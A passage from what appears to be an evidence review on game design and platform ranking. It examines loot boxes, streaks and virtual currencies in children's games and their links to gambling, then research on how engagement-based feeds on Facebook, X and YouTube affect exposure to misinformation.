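Most surveys of gaming disorder rely on questionnaires instead of interviews with a clinician, and even a good questionnaire can overstate how common a rare condition is. Suppose 3% of children have the disorder, and a questionnaire detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the children without it. It will flag 2.7% of all children correctly and 4.85% wrongly, so the survey will report about 7.5%.

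Many young people also stop meeting the criteria. In a repeated survey of young Germans, between 23% and 36% of those who met the criteria in one round still met them in the next, depending on the year. The survey starts at age ten, so it doesn't cover Roblox's youngest players.

### How games bring players back and get them to spend

Loot boxes, like slot machines, pay out after an unpredictable number of tries, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. People learn a behaviour quickly under such a schedule and repeat it often, as Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*.

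Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the dragon a girl wants. She will need 100 boxes on average, which cost $200. However, 37% of players will still have no dragon after 100 boxes, and 13% will have none after 200. A player who has opened 100 boxes without success can expect to need another 100, the same as a new player. But she may find it harder to stop, because stopping means accepting that she spent $200 for nothing.

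*Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other features that loot boxes share with gambling. One is the near miss, such as an animation that almost stops on the prize the player wants. Near misses make gamblers keep playing. The other is speed, since players can open one box straight after another. Gambling researchers consider the speed of play one of the strongest predictors of addictive behaviour.

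A daily streak uses the fear of loss, because the longer a player has kept it going, the more she loses by missing a day. Suppose a game gives one coin on the first day, two on the second and so on, but starts again at one if she misses a day. If she misses a day after a two-day streak, she gets three fewer coins that day and every day afterwards than if she had kept playing. After a 20-day streak, she gets 21 fewer. Meschik and colleagues report that players often compare daily rewards to work but still try to collect them.

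Limited-time offers give children less time to think before they buy. A child who wants a hat in a game on Tuesday may forget about it by Saturday, or her parents may say no, but if the offer ends at midnight, she has to decide that day. Some players find these offers exciting, so they aren't purely harmful.

Virtual currencies make prices hard to see. Suppose a game sells 400 tokens for $5 and 1,000 for $10, and a hat costs 450 tokens. The hat seems to cost $4.50, but a child has to spend $10 to get it. She then has 550 tokens left, which she can use only to buy something else.

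In 2023 and 2024, Taylor Hardwick and Marcus Carter of the University of Sydney interviewed 22 children aged 7 to 14, 18 of whom played Roblox, along with their parents. The researchers gave each child a debit card with A$20 to spend on anything, so the interviews could cover real decisions. *Literally just child gambling* (2025) reports that children called currency conversions "scary" and often spent more than they meant to. Many felt misled, and some purchases led to family arguments.

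The 22 interviews show that some children in this age group don't know what they are paying, which is another reason to doubt that their spending shows what they value. So few interviews can't show how common these experiences are. A second Sydney study, from 2026, concluded that nearly all Roblox games deceive children into overspending, according to Information Age's *Roblox sucking up money from young players*. To measure how much children overspend, researchers would have to compare what children spend with what they had intended to spend.

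### Loot boxes and gambling

Buying loot boxes is common among young teenagers. *Loot box consumption by adolescents pre- and post- pandemic lockdown* (DeCamp and Daly, 2023) found that the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who bought them rose from 24.9% in 2019 to 31.6% in 2022 in representative American samples.

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more symptoms of problem gambling, which is gambling that damages their finances, work or relationships. Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies of 16,229 people and found a correlation of 0.26, so loot box spending accounts for about 7% of the variation in gambling symptoms (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Another review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), found a correlation of 0.27. The results varied widely between studies, and many of Garea and colleagues' participants came from paid survey sites that admit only adults.

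The link between loot boxes and problem gambling may be stronger in teenagers. In *Adolescents and loot boxes* (2019), a survey of 16- to 18-year-olds, those who had paid for loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for problem gambling as those who hadn't. Whether they had paid accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. But *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* (Díaz Peña, Kjellgren and colleagues, 2026) found no link between loot boxes and gambling symptoms after adjusting for other factors, though it did find one for in-game purchases in general.

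Participants in all these studies answered questions only once, so the results can't show whether loot boxes lead to gambling, gamblers are drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people are drawn to both. Garea and colleagues argue that the link is worrying in any case, because even if loot boxes don't create problem gamblers, they take a disproportionate amount of money from them.

The game Heroes of the Storm removed its loot boxes, which allowed a test of that second possibility. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (2019) compared players' spending before and after the change. Problem gamblers spent less afterwards, and those with the most severe problems cut their spending most. This suggests they had been paying for the element of chance and weren't just careless with money. The finding is fragile because the fall among problem gamblers was not statistically significant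 in some analyses that corrected for multiple tests. The study also wasn't about children.

### Following players over time

If buying loot boxes leads children to gamble, the purchases should come before the gambling. González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023), in *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder*, surveyed 2,213 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 17 twice, about six months apart. Those who had bought loot boxes by the first survey were 2.28 times as likely as other players to report online gambling in the second.

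This finding doesn't show that buying led to gambling, because the comparison included children who already gambled at the start. Buyers were 2.87 times as likely to gamble in the first survey, so the later gap could be the earlier one persisting. The study also found that buyers had four times the risk of a clinical gambling problem at the second survey, but this estimate is imprecise because only 25 children had such a problem by then (confidence interval 1.5 to 10.4).

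Eva Grosemans and colleagues surveyed 10- to 17-year-olds in Belgium twice, a year apart, according to the publisher's summary, Taylor & Francis's *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (2025). Use of gambling-like features in games, such as loot boxes and prize wheels, predicted more real gambling a year later, while gambling did not predict later use of these features. This is better evidence that the games come first, though the effect was modest and only 561 of the 2,289 children in the first survey took part in the second. The study also counted a single scratch card in a year as gambling, and scratch cards were the most popular kind.

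The clearest evidence distinguishing chance-based purchases from ordinary in-game spending comes from young adults. In *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025) followed Canadians aged 19 to 25. Among those who didn't gamble at first, spending on loot boxes predicted who had started gambling six months later, while buying items directly did not. Only 54 of these non-gamblers completed the second survey, and the researchers drew on data from their earlier, larger study to get this result.

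*Pay to Play or Pay to Lose?* (Vuorinen, Savolainen and Oksanen, 2025) surveyed Finnish adults every six months from 2021 to 2024. When people paid for their games mainly through in-game purchases, their gambling-problem scores were 28% higher than when they didn't. After the researchers accounted for how often people gambled, the difference fell to 10% and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that regulators should focus on gambling itself. But if in-game purchases cause problems by getting people to gamble, holding gambling constant removes that effect. The result is therefore as consistent with an indirect effect as with no effect.

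The evidence linking games to later gambling problems is more consistent for adolescents than for adults. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 review, covers five longitudinal papers on adolescents, all of which found that features such as loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling adverts predicted later gambling problems. Two of the four comparable papers on adults found the same. Even so, children who are drawn to risk might take up loot boxes at 12 and betting at 15 without one causing the other.

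### Where the money comes from

Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games during the past year. These payers spent an average of €170 each, but the top tenth accounted for 61.4% of the total. These 85 pupils, 11 of whom were aged 10 to 12, each spent between €400 and €12,000. They scored no higher than the others on a measure of family affluence.

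Among the heavy spenders, 14.1% met the study's cut-off for gaming disorder, compared with 4.2% of other payers. The other 73 of the 85 heavy spenders were below the cut-off, so heavy spending isn't a reliable sign of disorder. Pupils with gaming disorder made up 5.3% of payers and contributed 10.3% of the money, about twice their share, but most of the revenue came from others. The figures rely on what pupils remembered spending, and they can't show whether spending worsens the disorder or the disorder leads to spending.

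This concentration matters for any recommender that uses average spending, as Roblox's does. If spending on Roblox is similarly concentrated, a small group of players largely determines a game's average, and the system may recommend the game to many other children because of what that group spent.

### Playing time and well-being

People are bad at remembering how long they have played, so the best studies of playing time use game companies' records. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) combined records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo with surveys of people who played one of two games. People who played more reported feeling slightly better.

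In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players for six weeks, using play records from seven publishers and surveying the players three times. They found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse. Why people played seemed to matter more, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' point that long sessions can come from enjoyment or from a failure to stop.

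Both studies covered adults. They are strong evidence against the idea that an extra hour of gaming is bad for the average adult, but a few players could be harmed without much change in the average. If 5% of players lost one point of well-being and the other 95% gained 0.05 points, the average would fall by only 0.0025 points. The studies also compared amounts of play, so they can't show whether an hour spent trying to get a loot box is worse than an hour spent building a house in a game.

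A newer dataset records what people do in a game as well as how long they play. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* covers 11,080 players of PowerWash Simulator over 222 days and links individual events in the game to their answers about mood and motivation. Researchers could use the same method on a game with loot boxes, which would be a more obvious place to look for compulsive spending than a game about cleaning.

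In Busch and colleagues' German surveys, adolescents who played for longer or felt more stressed were more likely to develop gaming disorder and to continue to have it. Long hours could be a cause of the disorder or an early sign of it.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

When the WHO included gaming disorder in a draft of its disease classification, the Entertainment Software Association, an American trade body, said that the move "recklessly trivializes real mental health issues like depression and social anxiety disorder", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes 'gaming disorder' diagnosis official*. The industry has an obvious interest, but some researchers share the worry. They argue that many people play too much because they are already depressed or anxious, so treating the gaming doesn't address the cause. They also fear that the label feeds a moral panic and stigmatises children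 who just play a lot. Some of the symptoms are also poor at identifying the disorder, since players with and without it report playing to escape bad feelings.

Nagata and colleagues reply that most psychiatric conditions overlap with others, and that a way of coping can become a disorder in its own right. Heavy drinking, for example, often starts as a way of coping. They add that a diagnostic threshold is meant to separate the few people who are seriously impaired from the many who aren't. Longitudinal research partly supports both sides, since mental health problems often come before the gaming problem, but gaming also seems to make some young people's mental health worse.

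The word "addiction" fits the minority whose play stays out of control for years better than it fits most of the people a questionnaire flags, because most young Germans who met the criteria no longer did by the next survey. A recommender can harm children whether or not their play counts as an addiction. Under Allcott and colleagues' test, a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, which can be established without a diagnosis.

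### Separating the recommendation from the game

None of these studies varied which games a child was recommended. They measured what happened to people who played a game or bought a loot box, and those people may have heard about it from a friend rather than through a recommendation. Roblox did vary its ranking in A/B tests, and spending per hour fell, but the results it has described concern money, playing time and return visits, not sleep or regret.

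An experiment could separate the two effects. A platform would choose games whose makers agreed to supply two versions, one with a daily chance-based item and one without. With parents' consent, it would randomly assign each child to one of the versions. It would also randomly either recommend the game on the child's home page or fill the slot with an agreed alternative, such as a game with no paid items. Children play what their friends play, so the platform would have to assign whole groups of friends together.

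Suppose that 10% of children play the game without a recommendation and 30% play it with one. Suppose also that children who are recommended the version with the daily item sleep two minutes less a night on average, counting those who never open it. If the recommendation affects sleep only by getting children to play, the extra 20% who play lose an average of about 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 minutes each. If the loss is only two minutes per extra player for the plain version, most of the harm comes from the daily item. If 30% of children would have found the game anyway, the recommendation had little effect, however bad the game is.

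Researchers could measure sleep, spending and regret within weeks, but measuring gaming disorder would take at least a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of children with the disorder from 4% to 5%, they would need about 6,700 children in each group, and more because friends would be assigned together. Roblox has more than enough young users. A university would need the platform's help to change what appears on children's home pages.

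## How ranking affects the spread of false information

Researchers have run two experiments on social media feeds, one with a platform's help and one without. The experiments are relevant to an accusation that combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that ranking shows people more false information, that seeing it changes what they believe, and that platforms allow this because it is profitable.

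### How much false information people see

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) compares six platforms. For each platform, fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain judged 500 posts per country, all published in October 2025 and drawn at random in proportion to their views. They divided the number of false or misleading posts by the total number of false, credible and unverifiable ones. An earlier round, *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), used much the same method in the spring of 2025.

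The last two columns of the table give the likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers in October. "Unreliable" accounts are those that repeatedly posted falsehoods, and "reliable" ones are mostly news organisations and scientific institutions.

| Platform | False posts, spring 2025 | False posts, October 2025 | Interactions, unreliable accounts | Interactions, reliable accounts |
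|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 27 | 12.7 |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 4.8 | 0.62 |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 8 | 0.7 |
| X | 11% | 11% | 11.9 | 1.26 |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 13.3 | 4.3 |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

These figures are more useful for comparing platforms than for estimating how much of anyone's feed is false, so they don't mean that a quarter of what people watch on TikTok is false. The samples cover only the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and leave out entertainment and sport. On most platforms, the researchers found posts by searching for keywords, half of which were either ambiguous or typical of false claims.

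Health accounted for 43% of the false posts. The most common false story in the sample was that diet, natural remedies or folk remedies can treat major diseases, so the man with the cancer diet is a fairly typical case.

Unreliable accounts got about 11 times as many interactions per follower as reliable ones on YouTube and more than nine times as many on X. Science Feedback calls this a "misinformation premium" and treats it as a sign that the algorithms amplify falsehood. The premium remained when the researchers compared accounts with similar numbers of followers.

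But a third group of accounts, many of which post mainly opinion, did even better than the unreliable ones on X, TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. On X they got 18.1 interactions. Much of the unreliable accounts' advantage on these platforms may therefore come from how rarely people respond to news organisations, rather than from falsehood itself. On Facebook and YouTube, the unreliable accounts beat both other groups. These figures don't compare a ranking with another way of ordering the same posts, so they can't show how much the ranking contributes.

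### Why falsehoods attract reactions

A ranking that rewards reposts will favour false stories if people repost them more often than true ones. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017. The chains involved about 3 million people and stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after the researchers accounted for differences between the accounts that first posted them.

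Bots spread true and false stories about equally, so they didn't explain the difference. The false stories were more novel than the true ones, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. Fact-checkers might pick unusually popular falsehoods to investigate, so the researchers had students check a second set of stories that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical.

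Twitter did not introduce its ranked feed until 2016, so users saw tweets in chronological order for most of this period. Much of the advantage of false stories therefore probably came from people's own choices.

Ranking can still greatly increase the effect of a small difference in sharing. Suppose 1,000 people see a story, and each repost shows it to 50 more. If 1% of viewers repost a true story, each viewer brings in an average of 0.5 others, and the story eventually reaches 1,000/(1 − 0.5) = 2,000 people. If 1.7% repost a false one, each viewer brings in 0.85 others, and it reaches about 6,700. If the ranking then shows each repost of the false story to 55 people instead of 50, the story reaches about 15,400. This 10% boost more than doubles the audience, but only because people were already so likely to share the story.

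In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied moral outrage, which they define as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong. They compared links from unreliable and trustworthy sources, using just over a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and from 2020 to 2021. On Facebook, links from unreliable sources got more angry reactions. On Twitter, the odds that a reply expressed outrage were between 1.35 and 2.66 times as high for these links, depending on the sample. The difference remained when the researchers compared links posted by the same users, so angrier audiences don't fully explain it.

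The researchers then asked 730 Americans how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. Participants were more willing to share headlines that caused outrage, and the effect was equally strong for true and false headlines. Another 745 people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and outrage did not affect how well they did. Outrage therefore seems to help true and false stories spread about equally, but unreliable publishers provoke more of it.

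McLoughlin and colleagues couldn't measure how much ranking added to the spread of false information. They point out that ranking may promote an article because readers are angry, even when those readers are angry that the article is false.

### Facebook's reaction weights

In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions alongside the like. From 2017 its ranking counted each new reaction as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on internal documents. Posts that got many reactions tended to keep people on Facebook. In January 2018 the company announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends, over passive viewing. This gave posts that provoked a response a further advantage.

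One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that this was possible. By 2019 the company's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, another summary of the leaks, also lists false health claims and anti-vaccine posts.

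In 2018, Facebook lowered the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four, and it eventually lowered it to zero. The first cut probably made little difference. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of reacting angrily to a false story about vaccines and a 10% chance of liking a friend's photo. With a weight of 5, the story scores 0.15 and the photo 0.10. With a weight of 4, the story scores 0.12 and still ranks first. With a weight of 0, the story gets no points from angry reactions.

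After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to company data scientists cited by Nieman Lab (2021). Overall engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of the Post's article. This is some of the most direct evidence that a ranking signal can increase exposure to falsehood, because Facebook changed the signal and observed the effect. But neither account includes the size of the fall or how Facebook measured it.

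The Post's critics think the newspaper made the original choice sound worse than it was. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that engineers had to give the new reactions some weight, and that it made sense for a stronger response to count for more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that all the new reactions had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Angry reactions therefore contributed few of the points across Facebook, but they could still contribute most of the points for a particular false story, and those points matter when the story competes for a place in someone's feed. The critics are probably right that nobody set out to promote anger, but this doesn't explain why Facebook kept rewarding it after its own staff had found the problem.

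Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts directly, for example by halving their scores. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." The demotions failed for the most popular posts. Some had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

### Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed

The angry reaction was one signal among many, so its effect doesn't show whether people would see less false information without any ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in late 2020, around the American presidential election, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The researchers showed a random group the newest posts first and left the rest with the usual ranking.

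On both platforms, people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which means it was about 69% higher in the chronological one. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms, so the number of untrustworthy posts they saw probably rose by less than the share did.

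The result is plausible because Facebook's ranking rewarded engagement but also demoted some posts and sources that the company considered unreliable. A chronological feed removes both the reward and the demotion, and favours accounts that post often.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook's ranking was not in its normal state. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and Guess and colleagues' paper didn't report them. Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% difference may have come from these changes.

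By a rough calculation, some of the difference would remain without the measures. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set to 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59.1. Without a 24% reduction, the ranked figure would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This calculation mixes two datasets that define "untrustworthy" differently. It also applies the correction to the whole experiment, although that began in September, before the election. Bagchi and colleagues note that false claims about the election may have been surging, in which case the measures had a larger effect than 24%.

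Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking might have produced different results, so the dispute is mainly about whether their finding applies to Facebook in ordinary times. Both sides' evidence indicates that a company can design a ranking to reduce exposure to unreliable sources.

X's ranking may be a different case. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that hundreds of American users would have seen in the ranked and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

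If activists are less careful with facts than news organisations, this ranking makes feeds less accurate. But Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account and didn't check whether they were true. Milli and colleagues' earlier test on Twitter also measured anger and partisanship, not accuracy.

There is good evidence that particular ranking signals can increase exposure to false information, but the evidence doesn't show that ranked feeds generally contain more of it than chronological ones. Whether a ranked feed does depends on what else is in the ranking formula.

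### Whether exposure changes beliefs

The 2020 experiment changed what people saw for about three months but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Many readers took this as evidence that algorithms matter less than people feared.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another explanation. Without involving the company, they paid users of X to use only the ranked or only the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 3,800 who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. But among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on made opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. It made these users 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald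 Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It had no effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other side.

People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who follows an activist because of the ranking will keep seeing that activist's posts in a chronological feed, so switching the ranking off doesn't undo its earlier effects. This could explain why the Meta study found no effect, since it only switched the ranking off.

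The two groups in the X study differed from the start, however. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it over the default and were older and more educated on average. The result held when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. The effects may also be specific to X under Musk in 2023.

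*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individuals can miss effects on society as a whole because social media users influence one another. If a man gets a chronological feed but his sister doesn't, she may still send him the false cancer cures she sees in her ranked feed. Publishers also keep writing for the ranked feeds that everyone else has. Removing ranking for everyone could therefore have a larger or different effect than removing it for a few thousand people.

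People can also change their political opinions without believing anything false, for example by making immigration a higher priority. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a more relevant experiment with about 1,500 participants. Simple changes to how the researchers selected and ranked posts affected the beliefs that participants formed, and the institute suggests that other ways of selecting posts could make beliefs more accurate.

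There is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, and some evidence that ranking can affect how accurate people's beliefs are. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X didn't test whether people came to believe specific falsehoods because the ranking showed those falsehoods more often. They also didn't cover health claims, which are the most common kind in Science Feedback's samples and could lead someone to refuse treatment.

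### Payments to publishers of falsehood

Publishers of false stories can earn money when ranking favours them. YouTube and Facebook share advertising revenue with accounts that are popular enough and follow the rules. On YouTube, 81% of the eligible unreliable channels that Science Feedback examined appeared to receive a share, compared with 90% of reliable ones. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%, though the 22% represents only 11 accounts. Science Feedback got similar results in spring 2025, when it also found Google adverts on 27% of unreliable websites.

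These figures show which accounts were in the payment schemes, but not how much they earned or from which posts. An account counted as unreliable if it made at least two false posts in a month, so some of the money may have been for accurate videos.

Generative AI makes it easier to profit from a small audience. Fact-checkers identified AI-generated images or video in 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube. The true shares may be higher, because the fact-checkers didn't try to detect AI-written text. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated falsehoods across all platforms had a visible label.

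One YouTube channel posted only videos of "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated woman in a white coat with fake diplomas behind her. In a video with 61,700 views, she claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The channel was in YouTube's payment scheme. At an invented rate of $2 per 1,000 views, that video would have earned about $123, which is too little to pay for a camera crew but a good return on a few minutes of generation. The channel's owner can make hundreds of these videos and rely on the ranking to promote the ones that people watch.

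### Is profit the reason?

Profit is a good explanation for why platforms rank by engagement. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when Guess and colleagues removed the ranking, and X's users became more engaged when Gauthier and colleagues turned it on. YouTube and Facebook also earn money directly from false videos by keeping part of the revenue from adverts that run with them.

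It is harder to show that platforms tolerate falsehood for profit. Facebook apparently lost no engagement when it stopped ranking posts higher for angry reactions, so its earlier formula had spread misinformation for little or no commercial benefit. This looks more like a mistake about what angry reactions measured than a profitable strategy, at least until internal research showed that the formula was spreading misinformation.

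Facebook's removal of its emergency measures after the 2020 election fits the profit explanation better. Some employees said in internal documents and interviews that the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth, according to a book that Bagchi and colleagues cite. Their account suggests a motive but doesn't show how much the measures would have reduced growth.

Politics can also affect how platforms treat false posts. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, under which Facebook had shown posts to fewer people if outside fact-checkers rated them false. Meta replaced the ratings with notes written by users, which don't reduce a post's reach. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Science Feedback says many people saw the retreats by several platforms that year as a response to political pressure in the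 United States. Its own figures don't measure the effect of Meta's decision, because they cover only Europe, where the programme continued.

The claim about profit has the weakest support of the three. Meta's documents on scam adverts include an estimate of the revenue at stake, but no comparable figure is public for ordinary false posts. In January 2026, Science Feedback requested data on what accounts earn from the platforms and whether particular posts contributed to those earnings. It made the request through a new EU system for researchers and had received no reply when it published its report in March.

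## Which users are shown false information

Science Feedback counted false posts but did not count the people who saw them. The average number of false health videos per user would be the same if a platform showed every user one a week or if it showed a hundred a week to one user in a hundred and none to the rest.

Personalisation pushes platforms towards the second pattern. When the man with the cancer diet watches a video to the end, the system raises its estimate of how likely he is to watch a similar one. It also infers broader interests, such as alternative medicine, from what he searches for and lingers on. If he subscribes to the channel, the system becomes more likely to show him its later videos. It also recommends what similar users have watched. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 people who watched the diet video went on to watch one that tells patients to refuse chemotherapy, while only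 one in 1,000 of all users watched it. The system will estimate that he is 150 times as likely as the average user to watch that video, and may put it on his home page although he has never looked for anything about chemotherapy.

The system can do all this without information about whether a video is true or why anyone watches it. A woman just diagnosed with cancer may leave the same viewing record as a man who collects strange theories for fun, but a false cure is far more dangerous to her.

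### Forty videos about vaccines

Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, used automated accounts to record what YouTube recommends to people who watch misinformation. In March 2021 each account posed as a 30-year-old in Virginia with no viewing history. An account assigned to vaccines ran a few searches, then watched 40 popular videos claiming that vaccines are harmful, for up to half an hour each. The researchers judged by hand whether the videos YouTube recommended alongside them promoted false claims. They ran ten accounts per topic because identical accounts shared only about 70% of their recommendations.

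The share of top-ten recommendations that promoted misinformation rose from 2% beside the first two videos to 13% beside the last two. After the accounts watched 40 videos debunking the claims, that share fell to 0%, and the share of recommendations that were debunking videos rose from 9% to 37%. YouTube chooses these recommendations partly to match the video on the screen, so some of the improvement may reflect the fact that the accounts were watching debunking videos by then.

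Even at its worst, the vaccine accounts' list was mostly not vaccine misinformation. The problem was much worse for 9/11 conspiracy theories, whose share rose from 14% to 43% before falling back to 13%. The researchers found no significant worsening for chemtrails, the flat earth or the moon landings, and search results didn't get worse for any of the five topics.

*Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) reports an earlier audit of the same topics, from mid-2019, with a different result for vaccines. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos received more debunking recommendations than other accounts did, although their search results contained more misinformation. For 9/11 and chemtrails, accounts that had watched false videos were shown more of them. The paper's summary reports the same for the flat earth, but the detailed results are mixed.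 Accounts that had watched false flat-earth videos were more likely than other accounts to have another one queued to play next, but they had fewer in their top five recommendations.

Hussein and colleagues suspected that YouTube was fixing problems on the topics journalists had complained about. If so, the fix for vaccines didn't last. When Tomlein and colleagues compared similar recommendations from the two audits, the share promoting vaccine misinformation had risen from 1% to 8%, and the share debunking it had fallen from 29% to 9%. They suspect new videos about COVID-19 were partly responsible. A longer report by Podrouzek, Gavornik, Bielikova and others on the team (2022) uses the same 17,405 videos, so it isn't independent confirmation.

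### What each kind of audit can prove

These accounts show how YouTube responds to somebody who watches 40 anti-vaccine videos in a row. They can't show how many people do that. Other methods answer other questions:

| Method | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with scripted histories | Program accounts to watch chosen videos and record the recommendations | How the system responds to a particular history | Few real people may behave like the script |
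| Matched accounts | Have one account repeat a real user's viewing while copies follow recommendations | Whether following recommendations leads to more of something than the user's own choices do | Takes the user's existing tastes as given |
| Volunteers' browsing data | Record what consenting people see and click | How much real people watch and how they get there | Doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations |
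| Platform records | Analyse the company's logs or experiments | What everybody saw and, with an experiment, what a ranking change did | The company controls access |

*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) also lists reading the code, where a company discloses it, and asking users about their experience.

Platform records should be the best evidence of who is shown false information, but outsiders often get only a company's summary of them. YouTube said that changes it made in 2019 halved the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" through recommendations, but without the starting figure, outsiders can't tell how much was left. According to Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, nobody outside the company had checked the claim against data on users' behavior.

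### What volunteers watched

Chen and colleagues had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020 that recorded the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. The researchers looked at channels that scholars had classed as extremist or as "alternative", a label roughly equivalent to "anti-woke" in other studies. These labels describe a channel's politics, so the study is only indirect evidence about false information.

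Most participants never watched alternative or extremist channels. Just 1.7% accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. That 0.6% is about seven people, so the figure is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs up to 4.6%.

Most viewers had chosen these channels or already held related opinions. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels. Participants who had expressed more hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched much more of both kinds of channel. About half of the views came from links outside YouTube, a somewhat higher share than for other videos.

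To test for rabbit holes, the researchers counted how many participants had followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, then narrowed the definition step by step:

- 7.3% had followed any such recommendation.
- 5.4% had followed one to a more extreme kind of channel than the one they were watching.
- 4.7% had done so without subscribing to the recommended channel.
- 3.0% had done so without subscribing to any channel of that kind.

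The last group accounted for 0.01% of all video visits. On a platform with 200 million users, though, 3% is six million people, and Chen and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound. The extension didn't cover phones, and the definition leaves out anyone who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation, perhaps before YouTube's changes in 2019. Gauthier and colleagues found something similar on X, where the ranked feed led people to follow accounts that they would keep seeing without that feed.

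Chen and colleagues rarely saw YouTube introduce people to alternative channels, but it made it easy for viewers to keep watching them. 48% of the recommendations beside a video from an alternative channel led to another alternative channel.

### A real user and three copies

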